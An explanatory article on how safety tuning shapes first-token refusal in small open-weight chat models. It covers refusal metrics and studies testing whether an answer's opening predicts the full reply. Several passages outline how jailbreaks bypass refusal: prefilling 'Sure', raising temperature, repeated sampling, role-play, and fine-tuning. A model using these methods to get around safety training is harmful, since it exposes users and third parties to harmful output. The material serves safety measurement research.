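# How Safety Tuning Shapes First-Token Refusal in Small Instruction-Tuned Language Models

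## How a language model begins an answer

First-token refusal is the tendency of safety-tuned chat models to open their reply to a harmful request with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so that the first word or two largely determines whether the model declines or helps. Developers create this tendency through safety tuning, the part of training that teaches a model to decline such requests. Researchers can measure it directly because a language model assigns a probability to every possible first word before producing one. Models differ in how strongly these probabilities favour a refusal and how easily a change to the prompt or settings reverses this. Much of the detailed evidence comes from small models whose weights anyone can download.

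### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is often a whole short word, sometimes a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Qwen3.5-2B, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in early 2026, has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. (The "2B" stands for 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

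Given some text, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. The software running the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. It repeats this until the model produces a stop token. Every later token therefore depends on the first one.

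Suppose a chat model has just received a harmful request and can begin its answer with one of only four tokens. The numbers in this example are invented.

| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Sure | 3 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Here | 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| The | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

At temperature 1 the four exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. They sum to 178.6, and 148.4 divided by 178.6 gives the 0.83 for "I". Take "I" to be the start of "I cannot", and "Sure" and "Here" to be the start of an answer that helps. (A real "I" might also begin "I'd be happy to", one of the complications in measuring refusal from first-token probabilities.)

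The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four would not change the last two columns. The logit for "I" is 2 higher than the logit for "Sure", so at temperature 1 "I" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. At temperature 2 the formula halves that difference, and the ratio falls to about 2.7. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, but neither changes which tokens are more probable than others.

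Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model in the example refuses every time at both temperatures. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. At temperature 1, about 17 answers in 100 begin with a token other than "I", and at temperature 2, about 42 in 100 do. Someone who sends the same request ten times has an 84% chance of seeing at least one such opening at temperature 1 and a chance above 99% at temperature 2. A tester who runs the model once with greedy decoding sees only a refusal and doesn't learn how likely other openings are.

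The developers also recommend sampling for ordinary use. For text tasks with Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen advises temperature 1 and a top-k of 20, which limits sampling to the 20 most probable tokens. For its Gemma 4 models, Google DeepMind advises temperature 1, a top-k of 64 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. In the example at temperature 1, this top-p setting would remove "The" and keep "Sure" and "Here".

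### Where the answer starts

Language models, chat-trained or not, all work by continuing a sequence of tokens, as explained in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. A chat model therefore handles a question and its answer in the same sequence. A chat template turns a conversation into such a sequence by wrapping each message in control tokens that show who is speaking. Templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both built on Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts markers around the user's instruction, while Zephyr-7B's labels each turn with the speaker's role.

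For many models, the chat template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the first token is the one the model generates right after it. Hugging Face warns that without the marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some models need no extra marker because the end of the user's message does the same job. A researcher who reads first-token logits with the wrong template, or none, is measuring a different prediction from the one that determines refusal in practice.

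The same mechanism lets a developer write the first few tokens of the assistant's turn, called a forced opening or prefill, and have the model continue from there. Hugging Face presents this as a convenience, for instance to make a model answer in a fixed data format. But it also means that the model no longer selects the first token. If the prefill is "Sure", the 0.83 probability of "I" has no effect, and the model generates the second token from its probabilities given "Sure".

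With thinking mode on, Gemma 4 models write a block of reasoning before the final answer, so the first generated token begins the reasoning and gives little information about refusal. With thinking off, the two smallest Gemma 4 models omit the block, while the larger ones still produce an empty one. Qwen3.5-2B has thinking off by default. Comparing first tokens across several recent models therefore requires checking these details for each model.

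### From text predictor to chat model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge corpus of text, which produces a base model. Given a harmful question, a base model might answer it, add more questions of the same kind, or continue as if the text came from a web forum, since all of these are plausible continuations. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on conversations, so that it answers requests in a chat format. Safety tuning trains it to refuse some requests. Developers usually combine several methods for both kinds of tuning.

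In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models write example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in them. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token in the example. For a model with the four-token distribution above, at temperature 1, the loss at the first token is about 0.19 if the example answer begins with "I" and about 2.2 if it begins with "Sure", so training on "Sure" pushes the model to change more.

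Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then adjust the chat model so that its own answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is typically a refusal.

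To see what tuning changed, researchers compare the probabilities of a model before and after. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P puts weight on tokens that Q considers unlikely. Suppose the base model in the four-token example gave "I" a probability of 0.10 and each of the other three tokens 0.30 (also invented figures). The divergence of the tuned model from the base model at temperature 1 is then about 1.5, nearly all of it due to the rise in "I" from 0.10 to 0.83. The measure is not symmetric, so the order of the models matters. Swapping P and Q gives about 1.6 here, but in other cases the two values can differ widely.

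Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) computed the divergence at every position in an answer for Llama and Gemma models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* introduced the term shallow safety alignment for tuning that changes a model's predictions mainly at the first few output tokens. Comparisons of this kind can mix the effects of learning to chat with those of learning to refuse. Gemma 4, for example, has a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version, but no published version in between that answers requests and has had no safety tuning, so the difference between the two reflects both effects.

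### Refusals, jailbreaks and test sets

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and compliance is a reply that carries it out. Refusals of harmful requests can be very uniform. On one set of harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and that an early Gemma model of 7 billion parameters began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. This uniformity makes it feasible to study refusal through a handful of tokens. Too much safety tuning causes false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. A model that began every answer with "I cannot" would be safe but useless, so Google DeepMind reports for Gemma 4 both fewer violations of its safety policies and a low level of "unjustified refusals".

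A jailbreak is any technique that gets a safety-tuned model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks change the prompt, while others change the sampling settings or force the answer to begin with particular words. Qi and colleagues also list further training on a few harmful examples as a way to undo safety tuning, although that changes the model itself.

The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that end in a response judged harmful. Qi and colleagues use this name only for tests under attack and call the same measure the "harmfulness rate" when there is no attack. They used the language model GPT-4 as the judge. An ASR depends on the judge, the decoding settings and the prompt format as well as on the model. Even figures from the same team can vary. For Llama-2-7B-Chat before any attack, Qi and colleagues report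 0% in one experiment and 1.5% in another.

Four sets of test requests come up again and again:

- AdvBench holds 520 short instructions that ask for harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes.
- HEx-PHI, the set behind the figures from Qi and colleagues, consists of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories.
- XSTest tests for false refusal with 250 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and adds 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

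### Small models and why researchers use them

"Small" has no agreed meaning. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on building language models into a phone app, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 to 7 billion as the practical range for a single machine. *Consumer Inference Systems*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, instead counts any model that fits into 8 gigabytes of memory after compression. Here, "small" means roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, a range that includes nearly all the chat models on which researchers have measured first-token refusal in detail.

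The current small Qwen models are four from the Qwen3.5 series, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the two larger ones the most intelligent models under 15 billion parameters that handle both text and images. Alibaba has since released an open Qwen4 model, but it has 35 billion parameters, far above the small range (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Google DeepMind's small models are Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. The "E" stands for "effective". E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters, or 5.1 billion including its large lookup tables for tokens, so anyone comparing models by size has to state which figure they use.

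Meta's small Llama models are older. Llama 3.2 comes with 1 or 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, while the open model Meta released in August 2026 has 30 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Recent papers also use Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, Mistral's Mistral-7B, and Hugging Face's SmolLM2, whose 360-million-parameter version is just below the range. Old models stay in use for years. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) still included Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, among the 11 models it benchmarked, and several of the best-known results on refusal are based on it.

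Researchers study these models mostly because they can download the weights. They can then read the logit of every token at every step, whereas a commercial service typically returns only the text or the probabilities of a few top candidates. They can also set the opening of an answer, retrain the model or alter its internal activations. If the developer publishes the base model too, they can compare the model before and after tuning. Other teams can check the results on the same weights, whereas a provider can change a hosted model at any time.

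Small models are also cheaper to study. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) estimates that the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, and those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model 1 gigabyte. The larger model fits on a single good graphics card and the smaller one on almost any laptop. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) uses three models of around 4 billion parameters because students and small teams can run them without a cloud service. An experiment with dozens of training runs, or a survey of twenty models, is affordable at this scale but seldom at the scale of the leading commercial systems.

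Small models are also worth studying for their own sake because people run them on phones. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) estimates that a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of at most about 3.2 billion parameters, assuming compression to 4 bits per parameter and no other app open. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports that Gemma 4 E2B and E4B run entirely offline on phones and on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi. A company that serves a model from its own data centre can screen requests and answers with additional filters. An offline phone may have no such filters, leaving the model's own refusal as the only safeguard.

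## Measuring refusal from first-token probabilities

To measure how strongly a chat model tends to refuse, a researcher has to reduce its first-token logits, often more than a hundred thousand, to one number. The three main measures can give different results for the same prompt because they include different tokens and combine them differently.

### Refusal mass and its log-odds

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, observed that each chat model begins its refusals with a few stock phrases. They collected the first tokens of these phrases in a refusal set R and added up their probabilities at the first step. The sum is the refusal mass:

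$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

In the four-token example, "I" is the only refusal token, so the refusal mass at temperature 1 is 0.83.

Probabilities are hard to compare near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks negligible, although it makes every other opening ten times rarer. Arditi and colleagues therefore convert the refusal mass to log-odds, which they call the refusal metric:

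$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

On this scale, the example's 0.83 becomes about 1.6, 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9. A value of zero means that refusal tokens hold exactly half the probability. When Arditi and colleagues prepared their test prompts, they dropped harmful instructions that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above it.

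Written in logits, at temperature 1, the log-odds are

$$\ln\sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} \; - \; \ln\sum_{t \notin R} e^{z_t}$$

In the example, this is 5 minus 3.41. The second term covers all non-refusal tokens in the vocabulary, including those that would not begin a helpful answer.

### The logit gap

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, make a narrower comparison. Their paper, revised in October 2026, defines the logit gap as the highest logit among refusal tokens minus the highest among affirmative tokens, at the first step after a harmful prompt:

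$$\Delta = \max_{r \in R} z_r - \max_{a \in A} z_a$$

In the example, with "Sure" and "Here" as affirmative tokens, the gap is 5 − 3 = 2. A positive gap means the top refusal token scores higher than the top affirmative token.

Li and Liu compiled their lists by hand from the first tokens that models produced in response to harmful, harmless and neutral queries. The affirmative list has eight entries, including "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here". The refusal list has 24, including "cannot", "Sorry", "However" and a few longer phrases such as "As an AI" and "I am programmed".

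Because the gap depends on only two tokens, it can miss a likely first token that is on neither list. If the logit of "The" in the example were 6 instead of 1, "The" would become the most probable first token, the refusal mass would fall to 0.26 and the log-odds to −1.1, but the gap would still be 2. Llama-3.1-8B often begins answers with words that are not on Li and Liu's affirmative list. When *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested it on open-ended questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 31.2% of the answers that were not refusals began with "The" and 28.2% with "To". A model can therefore comply with a request while its gap is positive.

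### The compliance–refusal margin

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use averages instead of maxima. Their margin at step t is the mean logit of a list of compliance tokens minus the mean logit of a list of refusal tokens:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

The margin at the end of the prompt, S₀, comes from the logits that determine the first token. Park and colleagues also follow the margin through the rest of the answer. In the example, the compliance mean is 2.5 and the refusal mean is 5, so the margin is −2.5. Negative values favour refusal, the opposite of the gap's sign convention. Park and colleagues credit the measure to Li and Liu, but the October 2026 definition of the gap differs from theirs in sign and in the use of maxima.

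The margin uses longer lists, with 26 refusal phrases and 21 compliance phrases. The software splits each phrase into tokens and pools them without regard to order, so "Step 1" puts the digit "1" on the compliance list regardless of context. The mean for each list covers only the ten tokens with the highest logits at that step.

Averaging makes the margin less sensitive to a jump in any single token, but it also dilutes a refusal that depends on one token, as first-token refusals usually do. Suppose the refusal list in the example also contained "policy", with a logit of −3. The refusal mean would drop to 1 and the margin would rise to +1.5, nominally indicating compliance, while the probability of "I" would stay at 0.83 and the gap at 2. This seems to happen in practice too. When Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with a multi-turn jailbreak, S₀ averaged +1.45, yet only 5% of the attempts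 succeeded. A first-token margin of zero therefore doesn't mark the boundary between refusing and complying.

### The effect of temperature

Refusal mass and its log-odds depend on the temperature, whereas the gap and the margin, computed from the raw logits, do not. These are the values for the four-token example:

| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Favours refusal when |
|---|---|---|---|
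| Refusal mass | 0.83 | 0.58 | above 0.5 |
| Refusal log-odds | 1.6 | 0.3 | above 0 |
| Logit gap | 2 | 2 | above 0 |
| Compliance–refusal margin | −2.5 | −2.5 | below 0 |

The log-odds fall by more than half when the temperature doubles, because each of the other three tokens becomes more probable relative to "I" and the log-odds compare "I" with all three combined. At temperature 3 the log-odds are −0.1, although "I" is still the most probable token and greedy decoding would produce a refusal. The effect can be much stronger with a real vocabulary, where a high temperature adds a little probability to each of many thousands of unlikely tokens.

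Arditi and colleagues apply the softmax to the unscaled logits, which is equivalent to using temperature 1. The resulting probabilities describe the model itself and not a particular sampling setup. Some generation software reports scores only after dividing them by the temperature. At temperature 2, the gap and margin computed from such scores are 1 and −1.25, which have the right signs but are half the correct size.

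### Choosing the refusal tokens

All three measures need a list of refusal tokens, and for refusal mass the list should suit the model. Researchers usually build this list by running the chat model, with its proper template, on a batch of harmful requests and averaging the probability of each possible first token over the batch. They then repeat this with harmless requests and keep the tokens that rank high on the harmful batch but low on the harmless one. Without the second batch, the list could include tokens that begin many answers, whether or not they are refusals.

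Arditi and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2B, for which they plot the ten most probable first tokens, averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The model's refusals generally begin with "I", so they made "I" the entire refusal set. A second plot shows that the resulting log-odds separate the harmful instructions from the harmless ones. They chose one set for each of five families:

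| Chat model family | Sizes in the study (billions of parameters) | Token numbers in the set | Refusals begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | 40 and 2121 | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | 235285 | "I cannot" |
| Yi (from the Chinese company 01.AI) | 6, 34 | 59597 | "I'm sorry" |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13, 70 | 306 | "I cannot" |
| Llama-3 | 8, 70 | 40 | "I cannot" |

Each set contains only the token for "I", except Qwen's, which also contains "As". The token for "I" has a different number in most of the vocabularies. A wrong number is easy to overlook because it still yields a probability, but for an unrelated token. The paper gives Gemma's token as 234285 in one caption, apparently a misprint.

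In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) repeated the averaging on Llama-3 8B with their toolkit for building and analysing conversational agents. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, the probabilities were much more spread out, and the leading token, "Here", averaged only 0.26. This contrast makes a one-token set workable for this model. However, an average of 0.95 could mean that "I" has a probability of 0.95 on every request, or that it is nearly certain on most requests and nearly absent on a few. The model would be most likely to comply with those few, so the averages are suitable for choosing tokens but not for judging how safe a model is.

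Another check uses finished answers instead of probabilities. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* generated 10 answers per question with Llama-3.1-8B and 8 with Qwen3-8B, sorted them into refusals and other answers, and counted the first tokens. It chose "I" for Llama and both "I" and "As" for Qwen, the same tokens Arditi and colleagues had chosen for older models in both families. The large majority of refusals began with these tokens, and almost none of the compliant answers did.

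Researchers can also use the model's own probabilities to choose the refusal tokens. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that strongly encourages refusal, and once with no system prompt. Subtracting the second set from the first shows which tokens the prompt makes more likely. This avoids a hand-made list, which *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) names as a drawback of refusal mass. However, the method assumes that the model refuses in the same words with or without the prompt.

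### Reading more than one token

The first token of a refusal is rarely the word that declines. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) lists ten refusals token by token. In all ten, "sorry" is the third token, and the word that declines, such as "cannot" or the "can" of "can't", is the seventh. The initial "I" is a proxy for what usually follows. In the four-token example, if one in ten answers beginning with "I" began "I'd be happy to", the probability of a refusal beginning with "I" would be 0.75 instead of 0.83.

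Scoring a longer opening reduces this ambiguity. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of the three-token opening "I can't", which is the product of three conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{I can't}) = p(\text{I}) \times p(\text{can} \mid \text{I}) \times p(\text{'t} \mid \text{I can})$$

The researchers append the opening to the prompt and read off the three values, so the model still doesn't have to generate anything. They sum the results for the phrase with a straight apostrophe and with a curly one, because the two produce different tokens. The opening accounts for about 88% of the refusals in their set of 11,000 labelled answers. The measure doesn't count the other 12%, such as those starting with "I'm sorry".

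*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on false refusals, extends the idea to a list of refusal phrases, including "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not ethical". It multiplies the token probabilities within each phrase and adds up the products. The sum is a valid probability only if no phrase is the beginning of another, since the same answer would otherwise count twice. The model also has to process each phrase separately, so this measure needs more compute than the others that avoid generation.

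*Do Stop Me Now* describes a method by Jain and colleagues that trains a special refusal token into the model. They put the token at the start of refusals in the training data, so the model learns to produce it first when refusing. The token's probability then directly estimates how likely a refusal is. This is useful to a developer training a model, but it can't measure a model that somebody else has already trained.

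### Access and cost

All of these measures can be computed from downloaded weights. Hosted models make this harder, but the gap and the margin do not require raw logits. At temperature 1, a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. The constant cancels in any difference, so log-probabilities give the same gap and margin as logits. In the example, ln 0.83 − ln 0.11 is 2, apart from rounding.

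The main obstacle is that a service may return log-probabilities for only the top 20 or so tokens. This limit affects refusal mass least. If "I" is the whole refusal set and isn't among the top 20, its probability can't exceed 1/21, or about 0.05, so the researcher knows that the refusal mass is low. The gap can't be calculated when all the affirmative tokens fall outside the top 20, which is most likely when the model strongly favours refusal. The researcher can then only calculate a lower bound for the gap.

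Computing the margin requires the logits of up to 20 listed tokens, most of them improbable at any given step. Park and colleagues simulated restricted access on Llama-3.1-8B by discarding all but the top 20 logits at each step of an answer. This left only 2 to 3% of the refusal tokens and 1.5 to 2.6% of the compliance tokens. Margins computed from the remaining logits were essentially uncorrelated with the true margins (correlations between −0.12 and −0.01 for three kinds of attack). Even with the top 200 logits, the correlation for one of the attacks was only 0.04. Researchers therefore need either the full logits or a service that reports the log-probabilities of tokens they select.

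All three measures take far less compute than generating answers. They need one pass of the model over the prompt, while a full answer needs another pass for each token after the first, plus some way of judging the result. Arditi and colleagues consider full answers, which they let run to 512 tokens, the most accurate test of refusal, but they used the log-odds to search inside their models for a direction that controls refusal. For Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, the search involves 160 candidate directions. Testing each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts takes 10,240 first-token readings, whereas full answers would have required generating up to 5.2 million tokens. Saving this compute is only worthwhile if the first token is a good guide to the rest of the answer, which researchers have to check for each model.

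### Why raw values do not compare across families

A gap of 5 in one model and 3 in another doesn't show that the first is harder to jailbreak, partly because models phrase refusals differently. Suppose two models refuse equally often, but one always begins its refusals with "I" while the other splits them evenly between "I" and "As". If the set includes both tokens, the two models have the same refusal mass. The second model's gap is still lower by ln 2, or about 0.69, because the gap uses only the most likely refusal token. If the researcher leaves "As" out of the set, the second model's refusal mass is also halved.

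Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are another reason. The 26 refusal phrases used by Park and colleagues turn into 51 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 48 for Gemma-2-9B and 36 for Mistral-7B, so the ten highest logits come from a different pool in each case. Typical margins also differ between models. Under the same multi-turn attack, S₀ averaged 1.45 for Llama, 4.51 for Mistral, 4.67 for Gemma and 11.97 for Qwen. The attack succeeded 5% of the time on both Llama and Mistral, although their averages would suggest that Mistral leans much further towards compliance.

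The word list can change the result even within one model. Park and colleagues tried five versions of their lists on 60 harmful prompts with Llama-3.1-8B. The average S₀ ranged from −2.6 with a five-word list to +4.0 with extra compliance words, but every version distinguished successful attacks from failed ones about equally well. The useful information was therefore in how S₀ ranked the prompts, since the position of zero depended largely on the list.

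Li and Liu also advise against comparing gaps across tokenizers, and their results show why. With their standard lists, Qwen2.5-0.5B has the smallest median gap on AdvBench, at 1.5, compared with 12.7 for Llama-3.2-1B and 14.8 for Gemma-2-2B. In a separate comparison across model sizes, which used one refusal opening and a different set of affirmative tokens, Qwen has the largest gaps and Llama the smallest, at 2 to 4. The two comparisons also include models of different sizes, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole reversal.

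Comparisons are safer when the tokenizer and the lists stay the same, as with different prompts on one model, or one model before and after further training. To compare model families, Park and colleagues rescale the margin for each model and attack. They set the average for harmful prompts to 0 and the average for harmless prompts in the same format to 1, and report where the successful attacks fall on that scale.

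## Does the first token predict the whole answer?

Several teams have compared first-token readings with full responses to test whether the opening of an answer predicts the rest. In a 2024 comparison on multiple-choice questions, the first token was a poor predictor of the full response. Later checks on refusals have found it more reliable, though with clear exceptions.

### A warning from multiple-choice tests

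Many benchmarks score multiple-choice questions by comparing the first-token probabilities of the option letters and treating the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model never writes out an answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models pick the same option when they do write one.

They tested six instruction-tuned models: the Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 414 OpinionQA survey questions on public issues. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. For the survey, they also varied the instruction, from a loose request to select one option to a demand that the answer start with a letter. They fine-tuned a classifier on hand-labelled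 examples to classify the written survey answers, which it did with 99% accuracy.

On the survey questions, the first token didn't match the written answer 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, the mismatch rates for these two models were 51.4% and 13.2%, and the rates for the Mistral and Mixtral models were between 9.0% and 15.1%. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 41.0% on MMLU by its written answers but 34.9% by its first tokens.

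Refusals caused much of the mismatch on the survey. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about half of the questions, and even on MMLU it refused every question about moral scenarios. Other mismatches were unrelated to safety. When the instruction included a sample answer, "C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama-2-70B-Chat, while the written answers varied much more.

A refusal token set uses the first token differently from the multiple-choice method, which compares only the listed answer tokens. Suppose a model is about to refuse and gives "I" a probability of 0.95, "C" 0.003 and "A" 0.002 (invented numbers). The multiple-choice method still reports C. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026), a study of small models that judge which of two responses is better, calls this a forced read because the method compares the listed tokens even if the model would have produced none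 of them. The study therefore also records whether the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is one of the listed ones.

Refusal mass compares the refusal tokens with the entire vocabulary, so it is not a forced read. In the example it would be 0.95, so it would detect the refusal that misled the multiple-choice method. The logit gap and the compliance–refusal margin compare only listed tokens, so the same check would be useful for them. All three measures still rely on the assumption that the rest of the answer follows from its opening.

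### Evidence that refusals show at the start

Some of the evidence that the first token predicts the whole answer is weaker than it looks, because it compares the first token with the type of prompt rather than with the answer. For instance, the Gemma 2B plot from Arditi and colleagues doesn't show what the model went on to write. Their main results indirectly support the first-token log-odds as a measure, because the internal direction they selected with it did control refusal in full answers.

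*Do Stop Me Now* has the same limitation, because its dataset labels every chat that ends in a harmful request as a refusal, whatever the model answered. It recorded the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens for about 3,000 chats and classified each chat by its three nearest neighbours. For refusals, the F1 score, which combines the share of refusals found with the share of predicted refusals that are correct, was between 0.997 and 0.998 (the maximum is 1) in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 1B. Given the labels, these scores show that the first-token distribution separates harmful requests from ordinary conversation almost perfectly, but not how well it predicts whether the model will refuse.

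*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examined the first tokens of open-ended answers to WMDP questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened 99.5% of the 3,713 refusals and 1.7% of the 32,967 other answers. For Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of 375 refusals and 0.8% of 28,969 other answers. These are the most direct figures available on how well one or two first tokens separate refusals from other answers, but they probably overstate it, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which start with "I". They would have counted a refusal in unusual words as an ordinary answer.

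*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), a paper on training models to refuse at any point in an answer, counted where refusal words such as "sorry" appear. Across 800 queries using six kinds of jailbreak, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a refusal word within the first five tokens in 478 answers. Of the other 322 answers, only 2 (0.6%) contained one later. The 70-billion-parameter version produced one within the first five tokens in 441 answers and later in 2. The count doesn't show whether the smaller model kept refusing to the end of all 478 answers.

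This pattern depends on how developers train the model. When the same researchers tuned Llama-3-70B with standard safety data, about 20% of the refusal words came after the start of the answer. With their own methods, which train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, the share was 50% to 55%. A first-token measure would underestimate how often such a model refuses, and could do the same for a model trained on reasoned objections that contain no stock phrase.

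### Answers that break the pattern

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, measured how often the first word fails to distinguish a refusal from a successful jailbreak. They collected pairs of prompts in which, according to an automated judge, the model refused a plain harmful request but complied with a jailbreak version of it. Both answers began with the same word, ignoring capitals and punctuation, in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) for Llama-3.1-8B and in 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) for Gemma-2-2B.

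The violations came mostly from a few of the 35 jailbreak methods in the dataset. In one example, a role-play prompt led the model to give two replies, a refusal followed by a compliant answer in character. Another prompt asked for several numbered texts, and the "I" at the start of the answer was a Roman numeral. Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers can usually tell from the type of prompt where the proxy will fail. That is reasonable for known methods, but the proxy needs to be checked again for each new one. The pairs include only successful jailbreaks, so the 10% is not a general error rate.

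Compliant answers can begin with "I" in more ordinary ways too. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) forced a model to begin its answers to 70 harmful prompts with "I understand you're asking". The model refused 41 and complied with 29. Forcing the opening probably makes compliant answers that begin this way more common than in normal use, but the result shows that the same first four words can begin either a refusal or a compliant answer.

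Scoring a longer opening doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared the probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with labels for full answers, using equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers. The AUROC was 0.764, meaning a randomly chosen refusal scored higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer 76.4% of the time (chance would be 50%). The result was likely modest in part because the labels, from a language model and human reviewers, were broader than a phrase search. Answers that redirected the user or declined only part of the request also counted as refusals.

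Refusals that come late in an answer are rare in current small models. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested a detector that compares the start of an answer with a list of known refusal openings, some of them learned for each model. A panel of three judge models decided whether each full answer was a refusal. The detector missed 2.5% of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, 7.4% by Qwen3.5-9B, 7.6% by Gemma 4 E2B, 8.2% by Gemma 4 E4B and 20.3% by Qwen2.5-7B. Across these and two larger models, only 4.3% of the misses were answers that began by complying and declined later, so late refusals were well under 1% of all refusals in the study.

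Most of the missed refusals deflected the request, objected to it or declined in words that were not on the list. One from Qwen2.5-7B began "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice". A measure based only on "I" would have caught it, but it would also have counted compliant answers that start with "I". Some of the misses may not have been refusals. When three people labelled 50 of the answers, their majority verdict matched the panel's on 45. The panel labelled the other five as refusals, and the majority did not.

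Stock refusal phrases also become less common at high temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B to harmful requests that the model refuses under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, 75.8% of the refusals had a standard opening, and at temperature 2 only 51.1% did. The share of samples that were coherent and did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, so a detector that looks for stock phrases would have greatly exaggerated the loss of refusal.

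An answer that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful or even readable. In a trial with Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p setting, an automatic check flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and nearly all at temperature 2. An answer may open with "Sure" and then become nonsense, which can't be predicted from its first token. For this reason, Arditi and colleagues scored harmfulness separately from refusal, using a model trained to detect harmful content.

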